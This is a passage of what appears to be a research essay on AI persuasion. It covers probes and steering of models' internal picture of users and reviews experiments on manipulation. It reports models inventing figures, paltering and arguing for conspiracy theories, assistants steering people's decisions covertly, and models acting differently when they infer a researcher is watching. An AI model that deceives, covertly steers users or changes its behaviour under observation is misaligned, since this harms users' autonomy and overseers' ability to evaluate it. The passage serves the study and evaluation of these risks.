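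Demographic details are also a poor substitute for such a model. Ana could learn Ben's age, education and politics without learning that he gets home at seven and thinks vegan cooking takes all evening. He told her this when she asked, and he would have told a persuader who had no personal data. Even a "non-personalised" persuader can read everything the target writes during the conversation. The 0.43 points in the *Science* study therefore measure what advance information adds to a conversation, and are little evidence of the value of responding to the target. Even the target's written explanation of their view may have added little, because the same reasons came up in the conversation.

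In research on conspiracy theories, the effect of facts is hard to separate from the effect of tailoring. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) attributes the success of earlier AI conversations to the AI acknowledging people's own arguments and then answering them with facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out which part of this mattered. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. The AI then tried to change their mind, and the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time.

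Most of the changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to persuade them, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of having a conversation. It became much less effective only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments. Costello and colleagues conclude that these conversations work mainly by supplying relevant and well-reasoned evidence against the theory.

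In every version where the AI tried to change the belief, it could draw on the person's own explanation. No version offered the same number of good facts chosen without regard to that explanation. The experiments therefore show that facts are necessary, but not whether facts chosen for someone else would have worked as well. The single message may have been enough because the person had already written down their reasons, which a conversation would otherwise have had to bring out.

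Offering many facts can also make up for not knowing which one a person needs. Suppose that each fact has a 5% chance of answering the doubt that matters most to that person. A persuader that offers 12 facts has a 46% chance of including the right one, and one that offers 37 has an 85% chance. If the persuader knows what the doubt is, it needs only one fact. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why the number of claims predicts persuasion. The others are that each claim adds a little to the effect, or that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first reason would also explain how o3 could do well with people while disclosing facts freely and asking almost no questions.

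An experiment that nobody seems to have run could distinguish between these explanations. A tester could have an AI discuss a policy with many people, then give each person either the facts it chose for them or the facts it chose for someone else who opposed the same policy. The number of facts and the length of the messages would stay the same. If the two sets worked equally well, tailoring the facts to each person would add nothing. If people were persuaded more by the facts chosen for them, the difference would measure the value of tailoring. The tester could repeat the comparison with 3 facts and with 30 to see whether that difference shrinks as the list grows.

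## Do models hold an internal picture of the listener, and do they use it?

Different computations can produce the same message, so some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text while producing a reply. If these numbers differ consistently between listeners who think vegan cooking is slow and those who think it is quick, the activations contain information correlated with the belief.

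That doesn't mean the model uses it. When Ben writes that he gets home at seven, the activations will carry traces of those words. A researcher could train a classifier to recover his worry about time from these traces, even if the model replies with emissions figures. To find out whether the information affects the reply, the researcher has to change it inside the model, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the reply changes. This is necessary because, as in Grace's problem with the south door, activations and replies can be correlated simply because both depend on the conversation.

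### Reading persuasion from transcripts

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on them. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, applied probes to persuasive conversations. Their probe takes an activation *h* and computes

*f*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* holds a row of weights for each class and *b* a constant for each class. This gives every class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "persuaded" scores 2 and "not persuaded" scores 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct class more probable, and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

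GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each class. Jaipersaud and colleagues ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and took activations from one of its later layers. They trained separate probes for whether the persuader succeeded, for five traits of the target's personality, and for whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility.

They tested the first probe on 401 conversations based on PersuasionForGood, in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children, and on 186 based on the synthetic DailyPersuasion. Both collections contain mostly successful persuasion, so they used GPT-4.1 to write extra failures for each. The charity test therefore mixes human conversations with generated refusals, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

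The probe's input was each conversation up to a given turn. Its detection score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the charity conversations, the score peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, all the target's turns, and was lower in turns 1 to 7 and 16 to 19. On DailyPersuasion, it stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 on the second-to-last turn.

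Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the cues to success are concentrated in the middle of conversations between people and in the last one or two turns of synthetic ones. This is because people tend to say about halfway through whether they will donate, then discuss how to pay and say goodbye, while the synthetic targets object until almost the end and then give in. The cues' positions therefore show when targets announce a decision, which may be several turns after their beliefs changed.

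Text after the decision can distort the probe's score. In one charity conversation, the target had already offered to help when the persuader remarked that such studies don't pay enough for a cup of coffee. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that late remarks like this lower the score because they sound like reasons not to donate.

The probe also seems to depend heavily on explicit words of refusal, since deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal strongly raised its estimate that the target had been persuaded. Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probe only with asking Llama and GPT-4.1 Nano for a judgement, so it is unclear how well a simple count of such words would have done. Asking Llama directly gave nearly the same best scores at about the same turns. The probe was much faster, but it added little information on this question beyond Llama's own answers.

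The probe's mistakes suggest that it responds roughly to how friendly the speakers sound. In one failed conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the target said they chose their own charities, then rose again at turns 19 and 20, when the speakers wished each other a good day. The agreeableness probe made a similar mistake in a successful conversation. Its score dropped at turn 6, when the target asked for more information about the charity, as if the question were resistance, but the target offered 50 cents four turns later. Llama may not share these errors, because a probe trained on so few dialogues may have learned a poor substitute for something Llama represents well.

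The main limitation is that Llama only read the transcripts, in which people or GPT models had written every message. The results show that the activations of a model reading a conversation contain information about its outcome, but not that a persuading model has this information or uses it to choose its words. Jaipersaud and colleagues didn't alter any activations to find out. They used Llama as a convenient stand-in and expect probes to be most useful on a model that is doing the persuading.

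The same probes might not work on a model that is doing the persuading, though. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their own future behaviour separately from behaviour they detect in a text. A probe trained on transcripts could detect successful persuasion but miss whatever the persuading model uses to plan its next message.

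### Changing what a character believes

Researchers have altered activations in simpler tasks, where a model answers questions about characters in a story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The probes could predict from many heads whether a statement about the milk was true. They couldn't predict from most heads whether Noor believed it, but they did so with over 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

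Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Direction of the push | Right when the belief is true | Right when the belief is false | Right on both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
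| "This is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction used to read Noor's belief had no more effect on the answers than a random one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger signal about what is true overwhelmed the belief signal. The last direction, which contrasts the belief with reality, doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered accuracy on true ones by ten points.

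That pattern could mean that the push only made the model more likely to say that characters are wrong. For Mistral, that wasn't the only effect, because the share of stories where it got both versions right also rose. In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push changed the answers without making the model better at telling the two situations apart. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, while the share of stories with both versions right hardly moved, from 37% to 38%.

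*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains more of how a model finds a character's belief. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup with the word "coffee". To answer, the model uses those marks to look back for the matching drink, but retrieves only the drink's own mark, "second". It then looks back again to find the word with that mark, "coffee".

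The researchers tested this account with a second story, in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the activations from the end of that question into the original run. If the activations already held the answer, the output should be "tea". If they held only the mark "first drink", the output should be "beer", because beer came first in the original story. Copying from layers after the 56th gave "tea", and copying from layers 34 to 52 gave "beer". "Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, so this result is hard to explain unless the model uses such marks.

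Prakash and colleagues also altered what a character could see. The model was meant to answer "unknown" when the character hadn't seen a container being filled. They replaced the model's activations for the sentence about who could see whom with those from a story in which the character was watching. The model then named the drink instead of answering "unknown".

This is good evidence that a model can keep a separate record for each character and use it, at least in the 80 stories per test, all of which had questions the model had answered correctly. But a model can look up a drink by its owner without understanding what Carla wants or how she would react to news about the cup. Prakash and colleagues think models use the same method of looking back for many kinds of reasoning about a text, and whether it counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. The stories also state who can see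 whom, while a persuader usually has to work out what its target has noticed.

### Changing who the model is talking to

Models form estimates of the people they talk to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displays these estimates during a chat and lets the user change them. When the researchers set the user's class to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none.

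The researchers trained one set of probes at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and another at the end of the user's last message, just before the model would reply. The first set was slightly better at identifying the user's traits, with accuracies of 94% to 98% against 91% to 96%, but the second was better at changing replies. To test this, the researchers used each set to push the model towards opposite versions of a user, then asked GPT-4 to match the replies to the versions. GPT-4 was right on 117 of 120 questions with the second set and 105 with the first.

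Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found a much larger gap of this kind. They trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the user from Llama 3.1's activations. One version of the decoder saw a single middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model and another saw every layer, and neither answered clearly better. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland for the user's country. With the decoder that saw every layer, Llama's behaviour gradually changed to match. With the single-layer decoder, the answer changed but Llama's behaviour barely did. In that case, the adjustment may have fooled the decoder without changing whatever Llama relied on.

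Choi and colleagues also separate what is true of a user from what the model assumes. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that they live in Japan. On real conversations, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by Llama's writing 73% of the time. A study of persuasion would need the same distinction, because a persuader will act on what it assumes about its target even when the assumption is wrong.

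Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a single representation for both reading and changing a model's picture of the user. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their income or how much they trust AI. The method compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and adds these to the activations of a second copy that is given only the question. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

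Shifting these numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user. An equally large shift to the uncompressed activations changed 21%, and a random shift changed 13%. The edits were not very precise, since changing one trait also changed answers about the others 37% of the time on average. The method learned to control answers to such questions, so the 78% is partly a measure of how well it learned to do that. But the edits also changed the main character of a story and a film recommendation, and an edit to the user's apparent intentions changed how often Llama refused requests.

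Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on messages in which users gave explicit cues to a trait scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages to Llama, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the compressed numbers from natural conversations scored 0.67 on such conversations. A probe trained on targets who announce their beliefs might likewise fail with targets who only hint at them.

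Both activations and behaviour suggest that larger and newer models form such estimates too. In research published on Transformer Circuits Thread, plain-language translations of activations from Claude models, including Opus 4.6, revealed traits such as a user's gender. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can report less confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher.

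These findings concern who the user is more than what the user currently believes. Unlike gender and nationality, which seldom change during a conversation, a belief can change with one remark, as Ben's belief about cooking time did. Holmov and colleagues leave tracking a model's picture of its user over a long conversation to future work, and none of the studies covered here follows how a model internally represents a listener's changing belief from turn to turn.

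### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether changing a persuader's internal estimate of its target's beliefs or values would change its next message to match. The version of MindGames with a form would be a good setting for this test, because nobody has to interpret the persuader's messages.

In a simplified game, the persuader wants the target to choose A. The target currently chooses C, and it scores B at −1 because it knows that B lowers public trust, which it likes. It doesn't know that A raises development speed, or that C does too. Which of these facts will win the game depends on whether the target likes speed:

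| Fact disclosed | If the target likes speed | If the target dislikes speed |
|---|---|---|
| A raises speed | A +1, C 0: switches to A | A −1, C 0: stays with C |
| C raises speed | A 0, C +1: stays with C | A 0, C −1: switches to A |

Suppose the target has said that it likes speed. The tester pauses the game before the persuader's next message and changes the persuader's internal estimate to "dislikes speed", without altering the conversation. A persuader that relies on the estimate should now disclose the fact about C instead of the one about A. A persuader that praises its own proposal whatever the target wants should still disclose the fact about A.

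To find the estimate, the tester could compare activations from many games in which targets like speed with activations from many in which they dislike it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) suggests recording the activations when the persuader is about to write. Across three models, it found that the best signals for steering came from when a model was about to produce a behaviour, not from text that displayed it.

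Natural conversations would need labels for what the target believes at each turn. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* has a language model write such labels, carrying unresolved objections forward from earlier turns. But its label for the target's desire depends only on the tone of the latest message, so a polite goodbye could produce a wrong label, just as it produced a wrong reading from the persuasion probe. People's own ratings would make better labels. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses ratings from 0 to 100 to test whether models can predict how far a conversation with an AI will shift someone's belief.

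The persuader would have to be a model whose activations the tester can access, which rules out o3 for outside researchers. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasonable candidate because anyone can download it and it did well in the revealed condition. It might write in its reasoning that the target likes speed, so the tester would have to keep the edit in place while the model reasons and check whether the reasoning changes too.

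The edit also has to be narrow, because replacing everything the model computed from the target's answer would be much the same as giving it a different answer to read. To check this, the tester should ask an edited copy of the persuader about the rest of the game, including the target's other values and what A and C do to speed. Changing an irrelevant value, or making a random change of the same size, would show whether any disturbance makes the persuader switch facts.

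If the persuader switched to the fact about C only after the relevant edit, and switched back when the tester reversed it, that would be strong evidence that it chose what to say based on its estimate of what the target wanted. If it didn't switch, the edit may simply have failed, since the model still has access to the target's original answer. The tester could check by asking the edited copy whether the target likes speed. If the copy answered no while the persuader kept praising A for its speed, the persuader could report its estimate of the target but didn't use it to persuade.

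## What the tests say about manipulative capability

Even if an experiment showed that a model chooses its words using an estimate of what its target wants, the model might not be manipulating anyone. Ana uses such an estimate when she tells Ben about the twenty-minute curry. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them.

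El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give a fuller definition of manipulation. Rational persuasion changes what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to make people's decisions worse or less their own. It often involves false beliefs, but a manipulator can also exploit someone's emotions without lying.

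This definition classifies influence by its process, whatever the result. Someone could honestly persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows the child is allergic to it. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising is manipulating the client, even if the client ends up healthier. The same coach may also cite good evidence about exercise, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

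MindGames is one of the hard cases, because winning depends on which facts the persuader withholds. The target can inspect each fact it hears, but not the ones left out. o3's invented figure for food waste is a clearer example of manipulation.

Whether influence is manipulative and whether it depends on a model of the target are separate questions, as these versions of Ana's conversation show:

| | Ana would say it to anyone | Ana chooses it for Ben |
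|---|---|---|
| Reasons Ben can inspect | She recites true facts about vegan food | She mentions the twenty-minute curry because he gets home late |
| Deception | She shows him a forged health study | She invents a doctor's advice about protein because he is worried about it |

A theory-of-mind test can help to tell the columns apart, but manipulation is a matter of the rows.

### Why a low score doesn't make a model safe

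A model that wins few hidden games against the rational bot may still be able to manipulate people, because much manipulation doesn't take the ability the game measures. o3 won only 6% of these games, but it persuaded about half of its human targets while asking them almost nothing. Similarly, Ana's forged study could work on many people she knows nothing about. A low score may also understate that ability, since one example game tripled o1-preview's win rate.

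A high persuasion score is also easy to misread. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI was more persuasive than elite debaters but lost its lead when it had to write at their speed and length, which suggests that it won by offering more information. A regulator who treated the original lead as a measure of targeted manipulation would partly be penalising the model for being informative.

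The best defense of theory-of-mind tests is that some manipulation requires a model of the target. Suppose a standard scam message fools 2% of the people who read it. If a million people read it, it fools 20,000, and the scammer needn't understand any of them. But if the scammer must deceive one engineer who controls a server, the same message has only a 2% chance of working. A scammer who can find out what this engineer expects and fears may do much better. A low theory-of-mind score is therefore more reassuring about attacks on one chosen person than about attacks on a large population.

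Modeling the target might also matter more when people are on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with about 3,200 people in total, in which a warning before the conversation reduced the AI's effect by about 46%. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The results may differ because the AI in *Just the Facts* was arguing against conspiracy theories and had good evidence to offer. Neither result shows whether a persuader that models its target would lose less influence after a warning than one that recites facts.

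A long deception also requires the deceiver to remember what the target has heard, predict what they will find out for themselves, and keep the story consistent with both. In Slater and colleagues' test, both models and people were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, even though the targets couldn't ask questions. A model that misjudges what its target currently believes is likely to give itself away eventually. But a model with the whole conversation in its context has a better record of its own lies than most human liars, and GPT-5 created the required false beliefs in 80% of tasks.

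A persuader can also get information about a target from outside the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals without telling them. It appeared to be slightly more persuasive when it adapted, but the study had only 24 participants, so this is early evidence. A persuader with such a sensor could adapt to a target's state without asking anything, so a test that only counts questions would miss the adaptation.

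### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The clearest evidence that models can persuade people of falsehoods comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

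The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that was trained further to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards, but with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
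|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguing for the truth gave the models little advantage on average when they were free to lie, but it did help produce the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. They had no easy way to check its claims during the conversation.

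The accuracy instruction removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and left the beneficial one almost intact. The harmful effect shrank partly because GPT-4o now failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard version's.

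It could do this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, a model can mention a real secret government programme from the 1960s but leave out the evidence that nothing similar is happening now. Even without the accuracy instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate. In the quarter of the standard model's conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points. Checking each claim separately won't detect this kind of manipulation, because the model deceives through its choice of facts, a skill that MindGames also rewards.

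After the first experiment, participants learned that the model had misled them and had another conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. These results are encouraging, but the correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims participants had just heard. Someone who uses a deceptive chatbot at home may never receive a correction. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, so committed sceptics might be harder to mislead.

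These experiments don't show how much the models adapted to each person. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect to large numbers of apparent facts, which would need little adaptation. They found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

The results for GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, show why a test should measure willingness and ability separately. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and usually argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Someone who saw only that it failed to promote conspiracies might conclude that it isn't persuasive, even though it persuaded people against the theory.

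*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues for measuring a model's attempts to persuade as well as its successes, because an attempt that fails in a test might still work on a vulnerable person outside it. The number of attempts shows what a model will do with its current safeguards, while the success of those attempts indicates what it could do without those safeguards.

### Influence that people don't notice

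Participants in the conspiracy experiments could see which side the model was on. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) studied assistants that hid their aims. In this trial, 233 people discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, with one of three assistants. One was neutral, one had instructions to influence them covertly, and one had those instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics to use.

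Both manipulative assistants moved people's preferences towards the hidden goal, and the one given the tactics wasn't clearly more effective, so a hidden objective was apparently enough. This fits the view that models don't need a special method to influence people, but the other assistant may have already learned the tactics from its training data. The comparison can't show whether either assistant relied on a model of the person.

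Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which the influence was also hidden, but the arguments were honest. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate a paid advisory scheme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions, such as whether to give every farm equal weight, and then recommend expanding or ending the scheme. Each decision had two defensible options, and the analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

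*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper on this trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. The coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right for 61%. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken the other side switched to the agent's in 60% of cases.

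When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Six analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip.

By Simon's definition this is mostly persuasion, since the agent gave honest reasons that the analysts could inspect, though they couldn't see why it had chosen those reasons over equally good ones for the other option. The coin flip decided which side the agent argued, so the agent can't have chosen its side to suit the analyst, although it may have adapted its arguments. The trial therefore shows that an AI can have a large and mostly unacknowledged influence without choosing its aims to suit a particular person.

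The result may not apply to every expert decision. The options were designed to be equally defensible, so accepting the agent's suggestion was a reasonable way to save time. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. As Wright points out, people who had worked on farms might have been less willing to follow the agent.

### From experiments to ordinary use

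In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay participants to discuss an agreed topic. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that arrangement in a field experiment that gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

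| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect is so small that a trial of this size could barely distinguish it from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political conversation.

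In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from election evidence. Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots to text voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted would stay engaged that long. If they were as persuadable as the people in Kalla's open conversations, the campaign would change the answers of about 4 to 7 of them.

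Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted, but many other things could have caused that, and advertisements aren't conversations. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a large real audience, but that report dates from 2024, when models were much less capable.

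The other reading of Kalla's results is that they reflect exposure more than ability. People from the same pool moved by 21 points once they had the open conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when the economic policy came up, which may have been rare, and it had to avoid being obvious. Timing may also explain some of the gap. If the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, its effect had little time to fade, while much of the covert persuasion would have happened weeks earlier. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

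*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, so the large effects in experiments are not limited to survey answers. A shift of one percentage point would also matter if it were real and widespread, because it would change 100,000 answers across ten million users.

The two readings largely agree about political persuasion, where getting people's attention is the hard part, but differ more about situations where people already give an AI their attention. Kalla's chatbot and Anthropic's coding agent both concealed their aims, but the chatbot moved people by about a point, while the agent settled most of the analysts' decisions. The analysts had to make a decision, had asked for help with it, and were already talking to the agent. People who ask an AI about a medical treatment, an investment or a relationship are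 in a similar position. For them, experiments may be a better guide than the field trial.

Anthropic has studied how Claude can distort people's beliefs, values or actions in everyday use. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, researchers examined 1.5 million conversations and found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 1 in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations) and signs of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000 (roughly 250). These figures aren't directly comparable with the results of a trial, because a transcript can't show what the user would have believed otherwise.

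### How developers and regulators define the risk

Official definitions of the risk mostly concern the effect on people. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. A draft of the ban, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covered deceptive techniques that were likely to cause significant harm and had either the aim or the effect of seriously distorting someone's behaviour. Because the aim was not required, the draft could have applied to a system that had no model of the person it was influencing.

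The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign it. The code refers to manipulation of both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Theory-of-mind tests are more relevant to manipulation of decision-makers, since a manipulator can't move on to someone else when the first attempt fails.

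Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result. Neither a low score on MindGames nor a large persuasion effect in an experiment would show whether a model has reached this threshold. A persuasion effect can be large even when the stakes are low and severe harm is unlikely.

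By contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk in its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version, from 2023, but the April 2025 version left it to OpenAI's usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Before that change, OpenAI's system card for o1 reported tests in which the model tried to trick another model into saying a codeword or handing over money. Both tests used simulated targets, so the results may not hold for people.

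### A test of targeted manipulation

Researchers have already tried most of the parts of a better test, but not together. Suppose volunteers choose between three phone contracts, A, B and C, and receive a bonus if they choose well. Each volunteer first reads a leaflet containing one error about contract A. Half the volunteers read that A has a cancellation fee, and the other half read that it has poor coverage outside cities. An AI persuader then has to get the volunteer to choose A, and may use only two facts from a list of ten.

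The limit on facts matters because a persuader that can recite all ten doesn't need to know which error the volunteer believes. If it can use only two, picking them at random will include the right correction 20% of the time. The tester can see whether the persuader mentions the fee to the first group and coverage to the second. If it uses the same two facts for everyone, it isn't acting on what each volunteer believes, however many people it persuades.

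Some volunteers should talk to a persuader that has been told which leaflet they read. If the persuader does well only with these volunteers, it can use information about a person's beliefs but has trouble getting it, as o3 did against the bot. If it does badly even with them, a failure to ask about their beliefs can't be the problem.

The tester should also show some volunteers the closing argument that the persuader wrote for someone with the other leaflet. Any drop in success measures how much the persuader gained by fitting the argument to the person.

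Counting the persuader's questions shows whether it had to discover the volunteer's objection or the volunteer volunteered it unprompted. The tester could make this count more informative by asking some volunteers to answer questions honestly but not raise objections themselves. If a persuader asks these volunteers nothing but still picks the right fact more than 20% of the time, it must be getting information some other way, perhaps from hints in their wording.

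People should report their own beliefs, so that success can't depend on the quirks of a simulated target. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests two useful additions. Participants say what they think the AI was trying to achieve before they learn its hidden incentive, and they rate the advice again afterwards. In the phone test, volunteers who stand by their choice after learning the persuader's aim and reading the full facts were probably responding to good reasons. If they change their minds, the influence probably depended on what the persuader had concealed. The tester would need a comparison group with an honest adviser, because people may reject even good advice when they learn the adviser had a motive.

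So far, the persuader only has to correct an error, which is helpful. In half of the conversations, it should therefore argue for a false belief, such as that A includes free calls abroad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an AI argues for an assigned answer whether or not it is correct. In these conversations, the persuader can't succeed just because its claim is true. The model may also refuse to argue for a false belief, and the tester should count refusals separately from failed attempts. The topic has to be harmless, and the tester should give every volunteer a correction at the end.

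For questions that have no correct answer, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) also recommends assigning the AI an arbitrary side and comparing it with an unbiased AI, which shows how far people would have moved just from discussing the topic. If people hold strong views on such questions, it recommends continuing for many conversations, since a few are unlikely to change their minds. Kalla's trial suggests that even eight weeks may do little if the topic seldom comes up, so the tester should record how often it does.

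None of this shows much about a model's limits unless the tester tries to bring out its best performance. Capability elicitation for this test would include giving the model examples of successful conversations, training it on the task, and using a version without safeguards. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. If a model still picks the wrong facts after all this, its developer has a much better reason to think that it can't tailor its deceptions. If it succeeds with false goals and its arguments work just as well when swapped between people, it is still dangerous, because it can deceive people without tailoring its arguments.

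The test would also have to be much larger than Moore and colleagues' experiments with human targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, a tester needs nearly 400 volunteers in each group.
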